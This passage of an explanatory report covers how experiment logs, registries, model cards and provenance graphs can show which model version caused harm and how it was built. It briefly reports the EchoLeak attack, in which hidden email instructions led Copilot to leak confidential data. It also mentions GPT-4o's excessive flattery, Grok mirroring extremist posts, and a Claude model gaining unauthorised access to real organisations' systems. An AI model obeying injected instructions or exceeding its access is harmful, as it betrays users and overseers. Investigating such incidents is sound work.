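# ML Lineage Records and Model Registries as Evidence of Why a Harmful Model Was Released

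## The records that machine-learning teams keep, and what an investigator needs from them

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a body of data. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, hospitals to draft notes of patient visits, and banks to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The teams that build them log the settings and scores of each training attempt, label versions of the data, enter finished models in a catalogue and write short descriptions for potential users. These practices grew largely out of engineers' own needs, such as finding the best of many training attempts or going back to an earlier model when a new one fails.

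A model can do harm once it is in use, as when a lender's model turns down people who would have repaid, or a note-drafting assistant leaves a follow-up test out of a patient's plan. Someone then has to explain why the organisation released the model. After-the-fact accountability means establishing what happened and who must explain it, and making consequences possible. The investigator, who may work for a regulator, a court or the organisation itself, often arrives months later and depends on whatever records the team happened to keep.

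Investigators depend on these records more than they would in most inquiries into software. An engineer can read hand-written code and find the rule that refused an applicant, but a file of weights contains no such rule. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, argue that nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour from inspection alone, and that the history of its training is just as hard to recover. Two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so repeating the training does not recreate the original record. If the team kept no log at the time, nobody can produce an authoritative one later.

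### Four routine records

An experiment log is a record that software makes during a training run, covering the run's settings, code version, metrics and output files. A typical example is MLflow, a widely used open-source toolkit for managing machine-learning work, in which a run is one execution of a piece of code, usually a training script. Its log holds parameters (settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step), metrics (scores such as the error on data held back from training), start and end times, and output files, including the weights. The engineer either writes logging commands into the script or adds one line that turns on automatic logging for common training libraries. The log's main purpose is to compare runs, and the documentation's sample code picks out the one with the lowest error. MLflow also has a field for a prose note about the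 run, which, unlike the other system fields, stays blank unless somebody fills it in.

One run can produce many candidate models. In an example from the same documentation, a run makes a hundred passes over the data and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights, at every tenth pass. The log then contains an accuracy score for each of the ten checkpoints. A person or a script chooses one to take further, but the log includes the reason for the choice only if a person writes it there.

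A dataset version identifies the exact state of a dataset at one time. Teams need it because training data keep changing as new rows arrive, a colleague repairs a column, or an outside supplier alters its cleaning rules without telling anyone. The dataset record in MLflow consists of a name, a short code that the software computes (the "digest"), a pointer to the source and, optionally, a list of columns and some summary statistics. The training script writes this record when it runs, if the engineer has included the command, so that a colleague can repeat an experiment on identical data. The record does not contain the data itself, and MLflow allows a team to log only a description of a dataset stored on someone else's server. If the server's owner later deletes the file, the investigator can see the dataset's name and address but cannot examine the data.

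A model registry is a catalogue of trained models with version numbers, status labels and links to the runs that made them. Teams use it to put models into service and to roll them back. An engineer or an automated pipeline adds an entry once a model looks like a candidate for use. MLflow's registry assigns the next version number and keeps the link to the source run, while people or scripts add tags (short labels such as "validation_status: approved"), a free-text description and aliases. An alias is a movable label, such as "production", that points to one version at a time. If the lender's live system loads whichever version carries the "production" alias, moving the alias changes which model is used on customers.

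A model card is a written summary of a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it as a one- or two-page document to accompany a released model, mainly to keep people from using models in unsuitable settings. Their template has nine sections, covering basic details (developer, date, version), intended and out-of-scope uses, test results, ethical considerations and caveats, among other topics. They ask for results by group and by combinations of groups, because a good overall score can hide poor performance for, say, older women. People write the card by hand, usually around the time of release. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, developers publish longer reports called "system cards".

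Accountability was already one of Mitchell and colleagues' aims. They list people affected by a model among the card's readers, and suggest that these people could use the card "to pursue remedies". But they also give developers considerable discretion over what to disclose. They accept that it may be impossible to provide details of the training data, and they state that the section on model details should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques. None of the nine sections covers who decided to release the model or what objections anyone raised.

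*Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation records information about its system automatically, and 47% said it still keeps some records by hand. The most common reason for keeping records was to monitor or improve the system's performance (74%), followed by checking that it works correctly and finding faults (65%). Some respondents also described, in their own words, what their organisations had recorded while building a system. Thirteen mentioned information about operation and use, nine mentioned design, and one mentioned data sources. These answers are consistent with organisations keeping records mainly to keep their systems running. However, they are only a rough guide to machine-learning teams, because the sample came from an online recruitment platform,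 most respondents had five years' experience or less, and the survey covered algorithmic systems of all kinds.

### A registry entry for a loan-scoring model

The following entry is invented, but its form follows the fields that MLflow offers.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | loan-scoring, version 14 | Name from an engineer, number from the registry |
| Source run | 7f3c91d2 | Tracking software |
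| Training data | applications-2026-q1, digest 9b41e07d | A command in the training script |
| Metrics | accuracy 0.87, validation loss 0.31 | The training script |
| Alias | production | Anyone with permission to move it |
| Tags | validation_status: approved; approver: m.okafor | A person or a script |
| Description | "Retrained on Q1 applications. Beats v13." | A person |

Suppose the lender discovers six months later that version 14 refuses creditworthy applicants over sixty far more often than younger ones. The entry gives an investigator a good start, because it identifies the training run and the exact state of the data, and shows that the team compared the model with its predecessor.

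The entry records much less about the release decision, meaning the choice to put a given model version into use, with its reasons, objections and conditions. The metrics cover all applicants together, so they don't show whether anyone looked at results by age. The "approved" tag doesn't show what the validation consisted of. Okafor's name appears, but the entry doesn't show what Okafor read before approving, whether a colleague objected, or whether Okafor or a script entered the tag. The loan team added the approver tag itself. The registry concepts in MLflow's documentation include no separate place for an approver or for reasons, though a team can put both into tags or the description.

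### Content hashes and the lineage graph

The digest in the entry is meant to work as a content hash, a short string of fixed length that software computes from a file's bytes. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing one applicant's income by one dollar will almost certainly give a different one. An investigator who receives what the lender says is the training data can therefore recompute the hash and compare it with the entry.

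An eight-character digest like the one above, in which each character is one of sixteen symbols, has 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. That is plenty to keep a team from accidentally confusing its own datasets, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to pass off altered data, because an ordinary computer can try billions of small variations until one matches. The 64-character hashes commonly used in security make that search infeasible.

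An investigator also needs to know what the software hashed. MLflow computes the digest of a standard dataset from the content and structure of its data. For large evaluation sets it uses a sample of rows, and for description-only datasets it uses only the name, source and column list. Two datasets with different contents could therefore share a digest even if nobody was dishonest. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, even a sound hash of a model file authenticates only the file and reveals nothing about the process that produced it.

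An investigator needs lineage records to trace the process. A lineage record links a model to the data, code, settings and earlier models that went into it. Together, these links form a lineage graph, in which the points are datasets, code and models and the lines are the steps that turned one into another. The standard vocabulary for these graphs is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. It has three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period and acts on entities, such as a training run. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. A handful of relations connect them, and the loan example can illustrate each.

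| Relation | Loan-scoring example |
|---|---|
| used | The training run used the first-quarter applications |
| wasGeneratedBy | Version 14 came out of the training run |
| wasDerivedFrom | Version 14 derives from the first-quarter applications |
| wasAssociatedWith | An engineer had charge of the training run |
| wasAttributedTo | Version 14 is the work of the credit-modelling team |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The engineer acted for the lender |

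W3C's provenance model separates use from derivation. A painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas, and the painting does not derive from that colour. Similarly, a training script may load a table and then discard every row, so a log showing that the script opened the table does not establish that the table shaped the model. W3C also requires the thing being described to have fixed aspects. A ​record should therefore identify a model by a permanent label such as "version 14", because "the production model" refers to whatever the alias points to that day. W3C gives the daily weather report as a similar example of something whose provenance is hard to determine.

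The W3C standard comes closest to addressing who answers for a release in its treatment of agents. When one agent acts on behalf of another, the one who delegated keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may not matter which student published it, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to. The same terms could describe an approval as an activity that used a test report, with Okafor as the responsible agent, acting for a risk committee. The standard can therefore be used to record decisions, though a team's software may never write such an entry.

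### Accountability, traceability and the investigator's four questions

Researchers who study algorithmic systems use "accountability" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it often means blame. Many follow the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens. In his model, as Chappidi and colleagues present it, an actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, which can examine the account and respond to it. The lender is an actor. A banking regulator, a court or the lender's own audit committee could each be a forum, and each would need somewhat different information. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, give a similar list: identifiable actors, some means of questioning them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make their actions and justifications traceable. Publishing a thorough model card makes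 a company transparent, but the company is not yet accountable in this sense if it never has to answer questions about the card.

Traceability links an outcome back to choices and people. Kroll (2021), in *Outlining Traceability*, holds that it requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. On this view, mechanical records count when they connect to human understanding and to the decisions behind the system. Engineers often use the word more narrowly. For Cesarano and Monperrus, a model is traceable when someone can list and verify everything it descends from and everything that descends from it. Their list includes certain policy decisions, but many tools record only data, code and settings. A vendor and a regulator can therefore both call a model "fully traceable" and mean different things.

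Ojewale and colleagues use two invented cases to show what an investigator needs. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. The reviewers need to know which version of the model was live in that channel, which prompt templates (the standing text that frames each customer's question) and generation settings were active, how the bank configured the gradual rollout, who approved the deployment, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. In the other, a clinic's note-drafting assistant may have contributed to delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. The reviewers also want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged, and what risk assessment accompanied the move from a small trial to wider use.

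Needs of this sort come down to four questions:

1. What ran? The investigator has to identify the model version and settings that produced the harmful output, at the time it appeared.
2. How did the team make it? This takes in the data, code, settings and earlier models behind that version.
3. What did the team know? Test results, warnings and complaints count here, and so do their dates, since a warning that arrived after the release could not have informed it.
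4. Who decided to release it, and why? The answer includes the people who objected and any conditions they attached.

The four routine records answer some of these questions better than others. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records *from* a system, which describe how it actually functioned, from records *about* a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. The experiment log, the dataset version, the registry entry and the model card are all records about a system. None of them shows what a live service did with a particular applicant at a particular time, so an investigator needs operating logs from the service itself to establish what ran. Experiment logs and registries are best suited to showing how the team made the model. Evidence of what the team knew may be partly in metrics and model cards and partly in messages and meetings. The loan entry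 records the release decision as a name and the word "approved".

### Two positions on whether the records suffice

Tool makers are confident that lineage records can show how a model was built. Databricks, the data-platform company whose engineers created MLflow, makes the strongest case in its help page *How do I trace a bad prediction back to the model*. The company says a team can "reconstruct exactly how any deployed model was built" because each registered version links to its training run, dataset, software environment and the exact state of the code. Mathes and Polyzotis (2021), of Google, had earlier introduced a lineage library for "debugging, audit, or collaboration". Their example questions included which dataset a model learned from, which settings the team chose and whether any tainted datasets required cleanup.

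In *Provenance Design and Evolution in a Production ML Library*, Pocock, Wonsil and colleagues describe a library that collects lineage without any action by the user. They used the records to reproduce models, generate model cards, fix bugs in old models automatically and debug models that other groups had built. The work on other groups' models is the most relevant to accountability, because an investigator also comes from outside the team and arrives late. But these engineers were looking for technical faults, which may not explain why a model was released.

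Databricks' promise also has conditions. The company tells teams to register their models, connect their code repository, use a particular store for input data and add a command that ties each run to its training dataset. If a team skips a step, the corresponding link may be missing. To answer which version produced a prediction, the page explains how to trace a version to its training run, but not how to trace the prediction to a version.

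Critics accept much of what the tools do but argue that it is not enough. Ojewale and colleagues argue that the tools serve developers' needs and often omit who approved a change, under what conditions and why. Where this information exists, it tends to be scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They argue that model cards do not fill the gap, because each card is compiled by hand at a single moment. They propose an audit trail, a time-ordered record of technical events and human decisions, built so that later changes to the record can be detected.

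Cesarano and Monperrus reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They want lineage graphs to include policy decisions, such as the test score a candidate must reach before release, and they find that current trackers and registries capture the graph only partially. The loan case illustrates their reason. Suppose the lender's rule had required at least 80% accuracy among applicants over sixty, and a manager lowered the figure to 70% the week before version 14 went live. The data, code, settings, weights and lineage links from the model to its training would all be unchanged, yet the lowered figure would be the reason the lender released the model.

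Databricks and the critics could both be right about the same company. Databricks promises an account of how a team built a model, while the critics mostly complain that there is no account of why it went into use. The dispute is about whether teams, in practice, complete the technical links often enough for Databricks's promise to hold, and whether they ever use the optional tags and descriptions to record a reason.

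## Identifying the model version and settings that produced the harm

An investigator usually starts with the model's output, such as a refusal letter or a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Databricks' instructions for tracing a bad prediction start one step later, from a registered version, and lead back to its training run. The first report may come from someone who has seen only the output. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

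### From the output to a registry version

Suppose the lender from the earlier example refused a 64-year-old applicant on June 11, and a regulator asks in October which model was responsible. The investigator would go through four steps:

1. Establish which output is in question and exactly when the service produced it. An identifier for the request is the best starting point. OpenAI, for example, lets users include a conversation ID when they report a problem, and can use it to find the logs, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).
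2. Find the matching entry in the serving log, which is the live service's record of the requests it received and the answers it returned.
3. Read the model's name in that entry. If the entry gives an alias such as "production", work out which version the alias pointed to at that moment.
4. Look up that version in the registry and follow its link to the training run.

Looking up the alias can identify the wrong model version, because the lender may have moved the alias since the decision. Suppose the lender pointed "production" at version 14 in April, moved it to version 15 on June 10, and moved it back two days later because version 15 ran too slowly. In October, the registry shows "production" next to version 14. An investigator who relies on that will examine version 14, although the lender used version 15 to refuse the applicant.

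Correcting this mistake depends on what the registry keeps. MLflow's *Model Registry* documentation does not describe a dated history of which model version each alias has pointed to.

Databricks has a separate registry in Unity Catalog, its catalogue for data and models. According to Databricks' *Set Registered Model Alias*, only an administrator or an owner of the model can set an alias, which at least narrows down who could have moved it. The record of an alias lists its name, the version it points to and some identifiers, but has no field for the previous version or the date of the move. A model version records who last updated it and when, but not who made earlier updates or when. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* also describes "chronological model lineage", but this shows which run produced a model at a given time, whereas the regulator needs to know which model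 was serving customers.

The lender may still be able to reconstruct the alias's move from other records, such as a log of requests to the registry, the history of its deployment software or messages between engineers. Even an exact date may not show which version scored a particular customer. A scoring service that reads the alias only at startup keeps using the old version until somebody restarts it, and during a gradual rollout two versions serve customers at once. A log that contains only the model's name has the same weakness as one that contains an alias. Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases* explains that in Google's registry, a command that names no version uses whichever one carries the "default" alias, which a team can reassign.

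The simplest protection is for the service to write the actual version number into every log entry, but an outsider would still have to trust the log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. They list it as a gap in current practice.

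### Settings that a model's registry entry may not cover

A correct version number identifies the trained model, but the decision also depends on how the service used it. If the loan model gives an applicant a score of 0.62 and the lender approves scores of 0.60 and above, the applicant gets the loan. If someone raises the cut-off to 0.65 in the service's code, the lender refuses the same application even though the model hasn't changed.

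Services built on language models have many more such settings.

| Setting | What it does | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions from the developer | The full text in force at the time, including anything other code added |
| Request routing | Sends each request to a particular server or model | The routing decision for that request |
| Sampling settings | Control how the service picks each next word from the model's probabilities | Values such as the temperature (how often less likely words get through) and the random seed |
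| Retrieval store | Holds documents that the service searches and adds to the prompt | A copy from the time of the output |
| Filters | Block or alter inputs and outputs | The filter's version and its decision |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, query a database or make a purchase | The calls, the results and any errors |

Even when a team versions its prompts and filters as carefully as its models, a model's registry entry won't necessarily show which prompt or filter was active on a given day. Some influences on a model's output also last only minutes. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that looks up a person's order history before giving advice. When the database limits the number of requests, the lookup fails and the agent gives generic advice instead. The model version and prompt are the same in both cases, so only a record of the failed lookup would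 explain the difference.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August. It attributed all three to its infrastructure.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial condensed copy of the company's account. After Anthropic changed how it spread requests across its servers on August 29, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reported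 the 16% peak. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

On August 25, a separate configuration mistake on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The remaining fault involved a shortcut for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes dropped the most likely one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this problem, and Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The same prompt could then work in one request and fail in the next.

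A registry alone would not have revealed the problem, because its entry for Sonnet 4 would have been the same on August 4 and August 31 unless Anthropic had also registered the server configurations. If an investigator had also known the time of a bad answer, but nothing else, they could only have estimated the probability that the request was misrouted. For a request in the worst hour, that probability was 16%.

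The rate of misrouting also varied by service. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, while on Google's equivalent it stayed below 0.0004%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Only the routing record for an individual request could show whether the fault had affected the answer to it.

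Anthropic needed several attempts to describe what had happened. On September 9, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on Anthropic's public status page, listed two faults. Three days later the company added another affected model, and on September 17 it published a full account of three faults. Learn Anthropic's copy of that account gives several reasons for the delay. The company's routine tests missed the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day the company changed how it distributed requests, but staff regarded the change as routine and did not immediately link the two. A dated list of infrastructure changes, set beside the complaints, would have been more useful than any model record.

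A similar problem followed in Claude Code in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes between March 4 and April 16. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from the prompt change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) noted that the model weights were unaffected.

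The investigator in such a case also needs the version of the application. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code, and two unrelated internal experiments had made the bug hard for staff to reproduce. Someone testing the same model through a different build could have concluded the complaints were unfounded.

### Grok's offensive posts in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had changed code "upstream" of the chatbot. The change brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using, and it was live for 16 hours. One of the instructions was "Reply to the post just like a human", according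 to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported xAI's statement that these instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.

*Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (KOST 103.5, 2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". If so, a registry would have shown the same model version before, during and after those 16 hours. The investigator would instead have needed the history of the surrounding code and precise times. The update went live on July 7 in California, when it was already July 8 in New York, so an investigator using a log without a time zone could misjudge whether a post came before or after the update.

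There were other possible causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to Grok's public instructions, which xAI had updated over the July 4 holiday weekend to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek thought Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably also played a part. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which suggests that users manipulated it.

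These explanations are compatible, and an outsider could not have ranked them. The best evidence would be the complete text that reached the model before each offensive post, including the system prompt, any instructions inserted by other code and the posts from X. The public instructions aren't enough, because code elsewhere in the service may add to them. xAI also had an interest in an explanation that didn't blame the model, its main product. That explanation may still be true, but an investigator would want the logs before accepting it.

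The fault can also lie in the model itself. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes to its training. A version history would have been a good place to start because the model had changed. The investigator has to establish both the version and the settings before deciding which caused the harm.

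### What the owner, a business user and an outsider can reach

The records that settle these questions are usually spread across several organisations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, based on what an investigator can actually obtain:

- White-box access includes the weights, the training data and the process that produced the model. The model's owner typically has it.
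- Grey-box access covers the deployed service, including its logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool calls, but not the weights or training data. A business that builds on another company's model is usually in this position.
- Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator or an outside response team often starts here, and depends on the provider's cooperation for anything more.

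Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's model in an assistant that can carry out transactions. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm finds a suspicious entry in its retrieval store, but the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The provider examines its own data and links the behaviour to corrupted examples in the model's fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset. The regulator has only transcripts and the version name it was given, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's conclusion as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low.

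During the Anthropic faults, a company using Claude Sonnet 4 could have logged every prompt it sent and every answer it received. Those logs would have given the right model name, but they could not have shown which of Anthropic's servers handled each request.

White-box access can be incomplete too, since Anthropic's privacy controls prevented its own engineers from seeing some of the conversations they needed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often partial, and they present their scheme as an initial framework that nobody has yet tested on a body of real investigations.

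### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and leaving archives until last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the quickest to disappear to the most durable:

1. The memory of the chips running the model, which the next request may overwrite.
2. The complete text presented to the model, including the system prompt and any retrieved documents.
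3. Network traffic and tool calls while they are in transit.
4. The working memory of the server and the software that coordinates the service.
5. Serving logs, including requests, answers and routing decisions.
6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add and remove documents.
7. Saved records of an agent's actions and its stored memory.
8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and lineage records.

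Most of the evidence about settings is in the upper half of this list, and the material that a registry catalogues is at the bottom. Unless the service saves the complete prompt, it is usually lost when the request ends, so nobody can collect it after a complaint arrives. Weights and training data last longer, but they usually stay with the provider, where the people who first notice the harm can't get them.

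A company's deletion policy can matter more than the typical rates of decay in the list. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If the lender followed a 30-day rule, it would have deleted the June 11 entry by mid-July, three months before the regulator's question, unless a law or court order required it to keep the log longer.

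Keeping these logs longer takes more storage and increases the privacy risk, as they can contain medical questions or bank details. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company can extend when an investigation requires it, with longer periods for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Searching the logs later can still be worthwhile. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that a review of stored test transcripts had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

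### What incident reports on AI agents should contain

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or buying goods, and its failures are especially hard to reconstruct because each action can change what it encounters next. Ezell and colleagues argue that existing public incident databases, which rely largely on news articles and voluntary submissions, lack the detail needed to find causes. They recommend that a report on an agent include:

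- the exact version of the model and of the surrounding system
- runtime settings that are not sensitive, such as the temperature and random seed
- links to any public model card or system card
- activity logs, with personal and other sensitive information removed
- the name and version of each tool, what it allowed the agent to do, which services or information it reached, and whether it required a login

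Ezell and colleagues want the developer and the business running the agent to keep fuller records that investigators can request. These include the inputs and outputs of every component, with timestamps and identifiers, and a change log for each new model version that covers both training and the surrounding code. For tools, the records should also include any errors and the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket.

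Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email. Researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions and get Copilot to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but its public notices left out the details that would explain why the attack worked. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions apart from the user's own request, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say that to find out, an investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences.

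## Tracing the version back to its training run, parent models and data

Once the investigator knows that the June 11 applicant's refusal came from version 15, they need to find out how the lender's team made that version. The registry entry identifies its training run. From there the investigator follows the lineage graph backwards, from each file or model to whatever went into it, until the records end or lead to another organisation.

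Suppose the team built version 15 to read loan officers' written notes as well as the figures on the application form, which would also explain why it ran so slowly. The engineers downloaded an existing language model and continued its training on the lender's data. This makes the downloaded model version 15's parent model, the one whose weights the training started from. The records in this invented example contain six links.

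| Link | Record for version 15 | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Version to run | Run c20e5b71 | Open the experiment log |
| Run to code | Commit 4ad19f0 | Read the training script as the team last saved it |
| Run to settings | Learning rate 0.00002, three passes over the data | Compare them with the settings for version 14 |
| Run to applications | applications-2026-q1, with a 64-character hash | Check a copy of the file against the hash |
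| Run to repayment history | An address on a data supplier's server | Open whatever file is there now |
| Run to parent model | "roberta-base" | Search for a model of that name |

A commit is a saved state of the team's code. Version-control software computes a commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier works much like a content hash. The links lower in the table are weaker because the file at an address may have changed since the training, and a name may refer to several models. The parent model also has its own lineage, including the text it learned from and perhaps an earlier parent, and the lender probably has no records of either.

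### How software captures the links

The simplest method is to record the links from inside the training script, as MLflow's automatic logging does. This captures what passes through the training library while the script runs. If an engineer cleaned the data the week before, the log starts with the cleaned file and doesn't show what the cleaning changed.

A pipeline metadata store records more of the work. A pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps, such as cleaning, training and testing, that software runs in order. Each step records its inputs and outputs in a shared database, and since one step's output is the next step's input, the records are linked without anyone entering the links by hand. Mathes and Polyzotis introduced a lineage library of this kind at Google. Such a store doesn't capture work that someone does outside the pipeline.

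Other tools put the records into W3C's provenance vocabulary, so that an investigator can combine material from several systems in one graph. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes one such tool, yProv4ML. An engineer adds its commands to a training script, and it collects files, settings and metrics, groups them by stage (such as training, validation and testing) and writes them out as a provenance graph. The paper also mentions MLflow2PROV, which extracts a graph from existing MLflow records and combines it with the history of the code repository. Extraction can connect a run to a commit in a different system, but it can't restore a link that was never recorded.

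Padovani and colleagues say most machine-learning frameworks write provenance in proprietary formats, which makes the records hard to share or combine. An investigator who receives exports from a lender, a data supplier and a cloud company would have trouble combining them.

A record in a standard format can still contain a wrong link. yProv4ML treats a logged item as an output unless an engineer declares it an input. If the lender's engineer forgot to do this for the application data, the graph would show the data as an output of the training run. A person would probably notice the mistake, but a program that searches thousands of graphs for models trained on a faulty dataset might miss version 15.

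The common tools also leave out some of what an investigator needs. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) say that MLflow and four similar products can track dataset versions, model versions and settings, but are not built to handle preprocessing steps (changes made to data before training) or choices about which columns to use. Their own list includes who made each of these changes and choices, and when.

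The researchers tested the idea on a simple model, a straight line fitted to data with one input. The record contained the training and test data, the steps that cleaned them and the formula for the line. Using Microsoft Excel, they removed the empty entries, rescaled the input to a standard range and arrived at the same formula. Without the note about rescaling, they would have found a line with a different slope. A large language model is too big to rebuild in a spreadsheet, but a missing preprocessing step would mislead an investigator in the same way.

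*Workflow Cards* (2026) proposes a summary of each run to accompany model and dataset cards. The template has fields for the code repository and commit, the hardware, the installed software, each step's inputs and outputs, and any anomalies or decisions during the run. A tilde marks an unrecorded value so that readers don't mistake it for zero.

To find out how much the existing cards leave out, the researchers wrote 33 questions and applied them to five fine-tuning projects. A language model answered using the cards, and two others graded the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.611 with every card available and 0.265 without the workflow card. This is good evidence that model and data cards omit most facts about a run, but weaker evidence for the workflow cards themselves, because the researchers designed both the template and the questions, and another language model invented the details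 of the runs. In a second test, which used records from a real climate-forecasting project, *Workflow Cards* reports that answers were nearly twice as good when a model received the card as when it had to query the provenance database.

### Where the trail breaks

Manual work is probably the most common cause of a gap. Padovani and colleagues point out that teams often prepare datasets through many improvised transformations and later lose track of them, so a second attempt produces a slightly different dataset. The same happens with the commands an engineer types while setting up a machine. Suppose someone at the lender opened the application file in a spreadsheet, deleted what looked like duplicates and saved it. The experiment log would contain a correct hash of the result but no record of the deleted rows.

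Code can go missing too. The log for version 15 gives commit 4ad19f0, but if the engineer changed the script afterwards and ran it without saving a new commit, the investigator will read code that isn't quite what ran. Padovani and colleagues suggest storing the differences between the last commit and the script that ran, along with every command and its output. Notebooks cause a related problem because they let an engineer write code in blocks, run the blocks in any order, and change, rerun or delete them. The saved notebook shows only the blocks left at the end, which may not produce the same data when run from top to bottom.

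Overwriting a model file breaks the link between a training run and its model without any visible sign. If a script always saves its output as "final_model", next week's run replaces this week's file. The log from this week's run still contains a valid address, but an investigator who follows it finds the wrong model.

Engineers can create a model without a training run by merging two models of the same design, usually in a short script that averages their weights. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.60 in the other, it becomes 0.40 in the merged model. But 0.10 and 0.70 would also give 0.40, so nobody can work out the parents from the merged weights by arithmetic alone. The merge may take only a few minutes and produce no metrics, so an engineer could easily forget to log it. To trace the merge, an investigator needs a record of the exact parent versions and their proportions.

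Training on another model's outputs creates a less obvious parent. Suppose the lender had too few officers' notes and asked a commercial chatbot to write 50,000 more. Version 15 could then pick up the chatbot's assumptions about older borrowers, even though it contains none of the chatbot's weights. The notes would look like any other dataset in the lineage graph unless the team had recorded which model wrote them, when, and from what prompts.

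### Copies, hashes and pointers

A dataset version may be a stored copy of the data, a hash of it, or only a pointer to its location. All three help an investigator find a dataset, but they provide very different evidence if the data have since changed.

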